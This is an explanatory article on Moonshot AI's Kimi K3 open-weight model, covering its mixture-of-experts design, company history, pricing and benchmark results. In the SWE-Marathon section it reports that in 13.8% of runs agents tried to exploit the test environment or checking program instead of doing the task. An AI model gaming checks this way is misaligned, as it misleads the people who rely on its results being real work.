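# Kimi K3: Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model

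## What an open-weight model is, and where AI stood in July 2026

Kimi K3 is a large language model, a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a large amount of existing text. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched it on 16 July 2026 US time (17 July in Beijing) and put the trained model online for anyone to download on 27 July. With about 2.8 trillion learned numbers, it was then the largest model available for download. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

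### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations that use learned numbers called parameters. Training starts with more or less random parameters and adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of tokens, to improve the predictions. Parameters are also called weights, especially when they are stored in a file.

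A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and the model's own earlier output. Kimi K3's window is 1,048,576 tokens, enough for several long novels.

Attention is the part of the model that links tokens to one another. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a "query" and compares it with a similar list, called a "key", from every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's information flows into the current one. In "Maria lent Tom her bicycle", "her" can pick up information from "Maria" this way. Because every token is compared with all the tokens before it, a text of a thousand tokens needs about half a million comparisons, while a text of a million tokens needs about half a trillion, a million times as many. The model also has to keep a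 record of every earlier token in memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this as a prohibitive bottleneck for very long inputs. At a million tokens, DeepSeek's redesigned attention needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory that its V3.2 model needed. Moonshot took a different approach to the same problem, using layers that keep a memory of fixed size.

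After attention, each layer of the model passes every token through a second network. In a "dense" model, the whole network processes every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits it into many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router. The router is a small learned function that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the best scores, so neighbouring words may go to quite different experts. According to Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3*, all but one of the model's 93 layers work this way, with 896 experts, of which the router picks 16, and two shared experts that process every token.

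Such a model therefore has two sizes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but uses only 104 billion, a little under 4%, for any one token. These active parameters determine most of the arithmetic per token and much of the running cost. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts, so the machine must keep them all in memory. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. File size is a poor guide to parameter count, though. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about a quarter as many parameters but takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). That works out at two bytes per parameter, compared with little more than half a byte for Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI stores the weights at lower precision.

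### APIs, open weights and open source

Most people who use large models do so through the developer's servers, either in a chat app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive its reply. API use is usually priced per million tokens. The customer never holds the model, so the developer decides who may use it and for how long. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). General access followed on 9 July. Anthropic at one point suspended all access to Claude Fable 5, apologised to its customers, and later restored access.

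A request may not reach the model the customer chose. Anthropic uses separate AI systems to screen requests to Fable 5. They send requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when this fallback happens and has said it affects under 5% of sessions. It says the fallback is for safety, because a model this good at finding security holes in software could do serious damage if misused. Customers also have to take much on trust, because Anthropic does not disclose Fable 5's parameter count, architecture or training data, as *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out.

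An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though its developer may keep the training data and some of the code private. Access to the weights lets outsiders check claims about the model. When Kimi K3 launched, The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* put its active parameters at roughly 50 billion, and DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gave the same figure as an estimate. The true number was about twice that. The Next Web also warned that no outsider could yet confirm even the total parameter count. Once the files were released, researchers could examine the model's design directly. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access information in their context, took the layout of all 93 layers from the released configuration.

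A user who has the weights can also modify the model, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. An organisation can run the model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send confidential documents to an outside company. It can also keep the model permanently, because the developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy. But the developer cannot repair that copy either, and safeguards that run on a company's servers do not come with the download. Within the limits of the licence, whoever holds the weights sets the rules of use, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* observed.

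Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, but companies and universities could host it privately. Moonshot AI recommends running it on linked groups of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation. Most users will still access the model through an API, but the open weights let them choose among providers. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, most of them at the same price as Moonshot.

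Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, published a version for AI that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Someone with open weights alone can change the finished model but cannot retrace how it was made. Kimi K3's licence alone keeps it from meeting the definition, because some large businesses that sell access to models must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot. The company's own materials consistently use "open weight", as Willison noted with approval. *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*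 (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) and the news report *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) both use the wrong term in their titles.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Much of the interest in models like Kimi K3 is in using them as agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a terminal for running commands or a web browser. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent as calling tools, changing the state of the system it is working in and adapting to the results. The model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that passes it the task, carries out the commands it writes, feeds the results back into its context window and repeats this until the work is done. Anthropic's harness for programming is Claude Code, OpenAI's is Codex and Moonshot's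 is Kimi Code.

Harnesses can vary widely in how much help they give a model. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with harnesses that supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, warns that differences in set-up make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. In Epoch AI's measurements, reported by The Decoder, changing only the harness moved the SWE-bench Verified score of OpenAI's older GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

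The effect is sometimes smaller. On DeepSWE, another programming test, Moonshot AI lists 67.5 for Kimi K3 in its own harness and 67.3 in an independent one.

A model's performance also depends on its reasoning effort. Current models write out working before they answer, and a setting controls how much; Kimi K3 offers low, high and max. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 at max effort on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. At low effort, the model scored about 50 or less on a later Artificial Analysis chart, which Willison reproduced. Running several agents at once is another way to use more computation on a problem. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the model's general release, reports that Sol scores 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9% in a setting that by default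 coordinates four agents in parallel.

Scores on AutomationBench, a test of routine office work across business software, differ widely between evaluators. OpenAI reported 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI, which used only the 600 public tasks, reported 29.7 for the same model and 30.8 for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis reported 53% for Kimi K3 on its own version of the test. Moonshot's run, the only one of the three that included both models, put them about a point apart, whereas comparing Artificial Analysis's score for Kimi K3 with OpenAI's score for Sol would make Kimi K3 look almost three times as good.

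Fallbacks also complicate scores, but only for Fable 5. In Moonshot's run of SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, 35% of Fable 5's tasks triggered a fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the score partly reflects that model's work. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered the result.

### The field in mid-July 2026

Just before Kimi K3 appeared, the two strongest models available to the general public were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored 60 and 59 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Fable 5 had led since 9 June. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Sol, generally available from 9 July, cost $5 and $30. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, but offered it only to selected organisations.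 Stronger models have come out since, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

More companies were quickly catching up with the leaders. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 55. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was added on 8 July with a score of 54, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed within two days with 51. Until June, according to Artificial Analysis, only Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model that scored 51 or higher. That cutoff narrowly excludes Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is listed at 50.2 in OpenAI's table.

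The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, also at 51, whose weights Z.ai had released on 16 June. It trailed Fable 5 by nine points. It is hard to say whether open models had been catching up, because scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at only six points, with GPT-5.5 at 60 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 among the open leaders at 54. By July the same two models stood at about 55 and 44, which suggests that the firm had changed the index in between. On the July scale, the April gap was nearer eleven points.

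Kimi K3 is much larger than any earlier open-weight model. The table compares it with the main ones. Kimi K2's figures come from Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
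| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Moonshot's models from K2 to K2.6 all had 1 trillion parameters, so Kimi K3 was nearly three times the size of anything the company had released before. It was also 1.75 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Until then, larger models had not always ranked higher. GLM-5.2 had less than half the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro but scored seven points higher on the July index.

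## Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI, 2023 to June 2026

Moonshot AI was a little over three years old when it launched Kimi K3. Its founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had worked since his doctorate on making language models handle longer texts, and the company built its first product around that ability.

### Yang's research

Yang was born in Shantou, in southern China, in November 1992. He entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 to study thermal engineering, but switched to computer science after reading about a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel, according to Caixin Global (2026). He joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. He played drums in a rock band called Splay, named after a data structure.

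He then did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, finishing in 2019 after four years. His advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who also led AI research at Apple, and William Cohen, a principal scientist at Google. According to a biography NVIDIA published during Yang's third year, he had written 11 papers in two years, nine as first author.

His best-known work from this period dealt with a basic weakness of the language models of the time. Developers usually trained them on short, separate segments of text, and nothing carried over from one to the next. A model therefore had to predict the first words of each segment with almost no context, and it could never link words further apart than one segment's length. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) saved the model's internal results from the previous segment and let the next one draw on them. Each layer could reach one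 segment further back than the layer below it, so a model with many layers could use information from much earlier in the text.

This required a new way of recording word order. Standard models numbered positions from the start of each segment, so the third token of one segment would have had the same position number as the third token of the next. Transformer-XL used the distance between two tokens instead. In one test on Wikipedia articles, the model looked back over 384 tokens in training and 1,600 in evaluation. Overall, Dai and colleagues found that it used context 450% longer than an ordinary transformer could.

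Yang was first author of *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), which presented a model that built on Transformer-XL and competed with BERT, a widely used Google model. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, but it ignored how those words depended on one another. XLNet learned to predict words in many different orders, so it could use the text on both sides of a word without hiding any. *XLNet* reports better results than BERT on 20 tasks.

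### The company and its chatbot

Apple tried to recruit Yang, but he preferred to work on his own start-up, Recurrent AI, which sold AI tools for sales teams and raised nearly $100 million. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he concluded that the data, computing infrastructure and training methods for large models had matured at the same time. He left Recurrent AI with a colleague, Zhang Yutao, and founded Moonshot AI in March 2023, though the awards organisation Innovators Under 35 gives the date as April. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, which is Yang's favourite according to Fortune (2026).

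Accounts of the founding team differ. Caixin Global names Zhang, who became chief technology officer, and Zhou Xinyu, Splay's guitarist, who took charge of model training. Other accounts list Wu Yuxin instead of Zhang. Wu and Zhou, like Yang, helped write the company's main papers on model design.

Recurrent AI received a stake in the new company, but five of Recurrent AI's investors began arbitration in Hong Kong. They alleged that Yang and Zhang had started raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers. Some news outlets have reported that the parties settled, but Caixin Global wrote in September 2026 that negotiations over equity were continuing.

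Moonshot launched its chatbot in October 2023 and called it Kimi, Yang's English nickname. Kimi could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at a time, and in early 2024 Moonshot raised the limit to 2 million. Yang regarded long context as a new form of computer memory. The long context made Kimi popular, and in November 2024 the company claimed 36 million monthly users.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi K1.5, the same month, but investors now cared more about model quality than user numbers. Moonshot cut its advertising, dropped the K1 line and put its resources into a much larger model, K2. According to the investment research firm Sacra, the chatbot's monthly users fell by 55%, from more than 20 million to about 9 million at the end of 2025. Sacra's starting figure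 is well below Moonshot's claim of 36 million, so the two probably counted users differently or at different times.

### Kimi K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It had 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active, and was the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens using Nvidia H800 chips.

Moonshot's engineers said that K2 relied heavily on the model built by DeepSeek, the company that had overtaken Moonshot (The Wire China, 2025). The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) compares the two designs line by line. K2 and DeepSeek-V3 both have 61 layers and the same compressed form of attention. Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 but still used only eight for each token, plus a shared one. In its small-scale experiments, adding experts improved predictions without adding computation per token. Kimi K3 goes slightly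 further, routing each token to one in 56 of its experts, compared with one in 48 for K2.

Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation that can each pick up different links between tokens. Using 128 heads would have lowered the model's prediction error by about 0.5% to 1.2%, but processing a text of 128,000 tokens would have taken 83% more computation. The small gain didn't justify the extra computation in a model meant for long agent tasks.

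Good training text was becoming scarce, so Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of it in different styles. An early version of K2 scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, after training on the original text ten times, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rewritten versions.

To teach K2 to use tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Language models simulated users and the tools' responses, and another model discarded failed attempts. For programming tasks, Moonshot also trained K2 in real software environments, where tests showed whether its code worked. K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 54.6% and behind Claude 4 Opus at 72.5%, all without extended reasoning.

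### MuonClip

Kimi K3 also builds on the optimizer Moonshot developed for K2. An optimizer determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a whole table of parameters together and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns do not dominate it. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same data and computation.

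On large models, however, Muon often made training unstable because attention scores could grow out of control. The model calculates each score by multiplying the matching numbers in a token's query and an earlier token's key, adding up the results and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each. It then converts the scores into shares of attention using an exponential function, so a token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the highest score soon passed 1,000. Scores that high usually lead to sudden jumps in the model's error, and sometimes training fails altogether.

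Existing remedies did not solve the problem. Capping the scores after they are computed still lets the queries and keys that produce them grow. Another method rescales the queries and keys before comparing them, but it needs the complete keys, which K2's compressed attention never reconstructs when the model is in use.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it compares each attention head's highest score, *S*, with a threshold, *τ*, which Moonshot set at 100 for K2. If *S* is above *τ*, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(*τ*/*S*). The score depends on the product of the two, so it is multiplied by *τ*/*S*. If the highest score is 400, for example, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, and the same text would then give a score of 100. Only a few heads have runaway scores, and QK-Clip leaves the rest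 unchanged. All the heads share one part of the keys, so for that part QK-Clip adjusts only the queries, by the full factor of *τ*/*S*.

MuonClip combines Muon and QK-Clip. During K2's training, the highest attention scores quickly reached the limit of 100, then settled at lower values after about 30% of the training steps, with the limit unchanged. The error curve in *Kimi K2* has no spikes over the full 15.5 trillion tokens.

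### From K2 Thinking to K2.7 Code

Moonshot kept K2's size for the next versions. An update in September 2025 doubled the context window to 256,000 tokens. K2 Thinking, released in November, reasoned before answering and could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Moonshot stored the model's weights in a 4-bit format, as it later did with K3.

K2.5, released in January 2026, added vision. According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. It compared several schedules with the same total amounts of text and image data, and found that including a small share of images from the start worked better, even on text, than adding a large share late in training, as developers had often done. Later training on visual tasks also raised K2.5's score on GPQA-Diamond, a text-only test of advanced science,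 from 84.3% to 86.4%.

K2.5 could also direct a group of agents, a feature Moonshot named Agent Swarm. A main agent divides the task among sub-agents, which work at the same time. Moonshot trained only the main agent, because it is hard to tell from a failed result which agent made the mistake. At first the main agent received extra rewards for starting sub-agents, since it otherwise tended to do all the work itself. It also received rewards for completed subtasks, which discouraged it from starting sub-agents needlessly. Moonshot gradually reduced both rewards to zero, until only the final result counted. Compared with a single agent on broad search tasks, the swarm raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0% and finished up to 4.5 times as fast.

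American companies also built on K2.5. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged basing one of its main products on the model, according to O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (2026).

Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI targets a $30 billion valuation* noted that the model reportedly matched GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on programming benchmarks. In mid-June Moonshot released K2.7 Code, a programming version that it described as token-efficient and the best coding model in the series.

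### Small trials of K3's design

While extending K2, Moonshot tested two important parts of K3 on much smaller models. In October 2025, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the form of attention with a fixed-size memory, in *Kimi Linear* (2025). Their model had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and combined KDA with some full-attention layers. It scored higher than a model trained with the same recipe but using full attention throughout. It also needed up to 75% less memory for its record of earlier tokens and, with a million tokens of context, generated text up to six times as fast.

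*Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a way for each layer to select which earlier layers' outputs to use. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, Moonshot reused the 48-billion-parameter design to train two models from scratch, one with the new connections and one with ordinary ones. Each was trained on 1 trillion tokens, then on about 400 billion higher-quality tokens. The model with the new connections did better on every task in the comparison.

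Both trials were careful comparisons, but Moonshot ran them itself, and K3 has about 58 times as many parameters as the trial models. Chen and colleagues did find a consistent benefit across several smaller sizes, which gave Moonshot some reason to expect the benefit to continue at K3's size.

### Funding and revenue

Moonshot's valuation rose slowly until the end of 2025 and then very quickly.

| Date | Round | Valuation |
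|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 million | $300 million |
| February 2024 | $1 billion, led by Alibaba | $2.5 billion |
| August 2024 | $300 million, including Tencent and Gaorong Capital | $3.3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| February 2026 | Amount not given | $10 billion |
| May to June 2026 | Led by Meituan, amount not given | $20 billion |
| June 2026 (sought) | $1 billion to $2 billion | $30 billion |

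The two rounds in 2024 match Caixin Global's total of more than $1.3 billion for that year. The valuations for late 2025 and February 2026 come from Yicai Global (2026). The Decoder dates the $20 billion round to May, but Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reports that it had not quite closed on 8 June.

That article also reported the $30 billion target, citing people familiar with the matter, and described the talks as early. Jiang's *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* gave the same figure, citing a person familiar with the plans. In June, then, $30 billion was the valuation Moonshot hoped for, and no investor had publicly agreed to it. Yang kept a large stake through all these rounds, and company filings in September 2026 still showed him owning about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity.

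Revenue figures are less certain because they are annualised, or projected over a year from the income of a short recent period. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $200 million in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants a $30bn valuation six months after being worth $4bn* (2026), and Sacra put it at $300 million in June. Sacra also found that sales abroad had overtaken sales in China in February. A $30 billion valuation would have been about 100 times the annualised revenue for June.

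## The launch on 16–17 July 2026 and the results Moonshot published

Moonshot released Kimi K3 to users on the day it announced the model. People could use it through the Kimi.com chatbot and its phone apps, Kimi Work (a desktop program for office tasks), Kimi Code, and an API for software developers. Memberships ranged from a free tier to $199 a month, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At first the model worked only at max reasoning effort, with the low and high settings to follow.

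Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights by 27 July, along with a technical report on the model's design, training and testing. For the eleven days after the launch, outsiders could use the model but not inspect it. Moonshot had not yet disclosed the number of active parameters, the training data or the licence.

Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while "consistently outperforming other tested models". Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, went further and wrote that the launch marked the moment when Chinese open models surpassed American ones. He was reacting to K3's first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages, as SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported.

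### What a long session costs

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if the input is cached, and $15 per million output tokens. The cached price matters a great deal for agents. The model stores nothing between requests, so at every step the harness must resend the whole session, including the instructions, the files the agent has read and the results of its earlier commands. If a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse its saved intermediate results and process only the new part. Kimi's pricing page describes this caching as automatic. Moonshot reports that over 90% of input tokens in programming work come from the cache.

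A programming session might take 200 steps and send an average of 100,000 tokens at each, for a total of 20 million input tokens, while the model generates 200,000 tokens. If 90% of the input is cached, the session would cost $14.40.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 18 million | $0.30 | $5.40 |
| Uncached input | 2 million | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Output | 0.2 million | $15.00 | $3.00 |
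| Total | | | $14.40 |

Without caching, the same session would cost $63. The uncached tenth of the input costs more than the cached nine tenths, so small changes in the cache hit rate have a large effect on the bill.

K3 was much more expensive than Moonshot's previous models. K2.6 cost $0.95 per million uncached input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, so the session would have cost $19.80 without caching, less than a third of K3's $63. K3 was still cheaper than its American rivals. Its list prices were 30% of Fable 5's. Its input price was 60% of Sol's, and its output price was half of Sol's.

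The real saving depends on how many tokens each model uses. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, which draws on the technical report, reports that K3's runs cost 38% as much as Fable 5's on Moonshot's in-house programming test. The gap in list prices is wider than that, so K3 probably needed more tokens for the same work, though differences in caching could also explain this.

### The demonstrations

Moonshot published several examples of K3's work on long tasks with the launch. In the most informative, models competed to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip (GPU), such as part of the attention calculation. A language model runs the same few kernels constantly, so a faster kernel makes the whole model cheaper to run. Moonshot gave each model an identical isolated computer and up to 24 hours to measure, rewrite and retest kernels in four tasks.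 Some tasks ran on Nvidia chips and others on chips from a manufacturer Moonshot did not name.

On four tasks that involved speeding up kernels, K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and substantially better than Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. According to Neurohive, it cut one kernel's running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds and another's by 73.6%. All the models had the same tasks, and running time is easy to measure, but four tasks make a small sample. The kernels also included KDA and Attention Residuals, both Moonshot designs, so K3's training data may have contained more of the relevant code than its rivals' did. A third party ran Fable 5, and some of its output may have come from the weaker Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Most of the models also took small shortcuts in numerical precision, which Moonshot judged acceptable.

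Moonshot added that an early version of K3 had done most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. On launch day, Kimi's website listed the Nvidia chip used in the test as the H200. Moonshot later changed this to "Hopper GPUs", the chip generation that includes the H200.

K3 also built a compiler, a program that translates code into a chip's own instructions, from scratch. The compiler, MiniTriton, is a smaller counterpart to Triton, a widely used open-source compiler for GPU kernels. MiniTriton matched or beat Triton on the test programs it supports. Moonshot then used it to train a small language model, and the error curve closely followed the one produced with the standard software. This is a demanding check, because a fault in almost any part of the compiler could spoil the training. However, Triton's code is public, and K3 had probably learned from it. Moonshot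 published no rival's attempt at the same task, so it is hard to say how unusual the achievement was.

The chip design attracted more attention. In a single 48-hour run without human help, K3 designed and checked a chip to run a tiny language model with an architecture like K3's. It used open-source design software and a generic 45-nanometre library, a set of standard circuit parts that researchers use for experiments. The design fits within 4 square millimetres, and its signals arrive in time at a clock speed of 100 MHz. In simulation, it produced more than 8,700 tokens a second. Its 0.277 megabytes of memory could hold at most about 550,000 four-bit weights, roughly one for every five million in K3. The run shows that K3 can take a small design through all the usual software steps, but not whether a manufactured chip would work or whether K3 could design one of commercial size. Moonshot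 AI later published the code for both the chip and MiniTriton, labelling them as demonstrations rather than products.

In the last example, K3 reproduced a known result about neutron stars, the very dense remains of collapsed stars. Three properties of such a star are related in nearly the same way whatever its interior is like: its resistance to changes in spin, how easily another body's gravity deforms it, and how much its own rotation flattens it. K3 read more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of Python and tested the relations on more than 300 models of dense matter. It also found inconsistencies in published formulas. The work took about two hours, and Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. Specialists can check K3's version because the answer was already known, but the papers K3 read also contained that answer, which makes the task much easier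 than finding a new relation.

Moonshot chose these examples and did not report in its launch post how many attempts failed. They show what K3 can do when a run goes well, but benchmarks are needed to measure how often it succeeds.

### Eight tests from Moonshot's table

The table that Moonshot AI published with the weights compares K3 with five other models on 45 tests. The models generally ran at their highest reasoning effort. The eight tests shown here cover programming, web research, office documents and scientific knowledge. Scores are percentages, except on FrontierSWE, which ranks models against one another.

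| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 | – |
| OfficeQA Pro | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 41.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
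| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 41.4 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 52.2 | – |
| CritPt | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 | 27.1 | 20.9 |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, which an agent completes by typing commands. According to the model-testing company Vals AI, they range from training models to administering computer systems. Each task has a time limit, and a program checks the result once the agent stops. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks in May, including one whose instructions specified one database language while the checking program expected another. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so the scores of K3, Fable 5 and Sol differ by less than one task.

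Differences in how testers ran the benchmark change scores by much more than that. Moonshot ran K3 itself and used the best published score for each rival. For Fable 5 this was 88.0, which Artificial Analysis had measured in the Terminus 2 harness. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Fable 5 scores 80.4 in Terminus 2 and 83.1 in Claude Code, each with a margin of error of about two points.

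Time limits may explain part of such differences. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on the repaired test had run out of time. With a longer limit, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4 on the official leaderboard in September (Snorkel AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*). That is lower than Moonshot's figure for K3, but the two scores come from different set-ups, so they don't show that K3 is better at this work.

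SWE-Marathon has only 20 very long tasks. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, more than the whole session costed above. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that in 13.8% of runs the agent tried to exploit the environment or the checking program instead of doing the work as intended, so the benchmark includes several layers of checks against shortcuts. K3's 42.0 is the highest score in Moonshot's table, but its lead over both Opus 4.8 and Sol is less than five points, the value of a single task.

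Moonshot also altered the test to suit its hardware. Some tasks require a program to reach a certain speed on a GPU. Moonshot ran them on Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced computing power designed for the Chinese market, and adjusted the speed requirements and reference solutions for that chip. It did not change the checks for correctness and cheating. Comparing the models Moonshot ran is still reasonable, because they faced the same altered tasks, but GLM-5.2's score comes from Z.ai. In the launch post, Moonshot described the tasks as the official version 1.1. It later corrected this, saying it had used the tasks as they stood on 9 July, before that version was final.

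Using the H20 could also have put K3 at a disadvantage on PostTrainBench, in which an agent has to train a language model. The official test uses the faster H100. Moonshot ran K3, Fable 5 and Sol on the H20 but used the official scores for the other three models. K3 still beat those three, scoring 36.6 against 34.3 for the best of them.

FrontierSWE consists of open-ended engineering problems, such as improving a compiler or training a model to predict protein structures. Agents worked on each for an average of 11 hours and solved almost none of them, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. K3's 81.2 is a "dominance" score, which seems to depend on the other models in the comparison, and not the percentage of problems it solved. A table in CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE*, from before Fable 5 and K3 were added, gives scores of 83% for Opus 4.8 and 79% for GPT-5.5.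 Moonshot's table gives them 66.7 and 64.9.

K3's ten-point lead over Sol on FrontierSWE is one of its best results, although the two models ran in different harnesses, K3 in Kimi Code and Sol in Codex. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the benchmark's September revision, which now scores each of 34 tasks from 0 to 100% and runs every model in the same simple harness.

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. K3 scored 91.2, the highest in the table. For this result, Moonshot compressed the context whenever it reached 300,000 tokens, a method it took from Anthropic's tests of Claude. With its full million-token window and no compression, K3 scored 90.4, level with Sol and still ahead of Fable 5.

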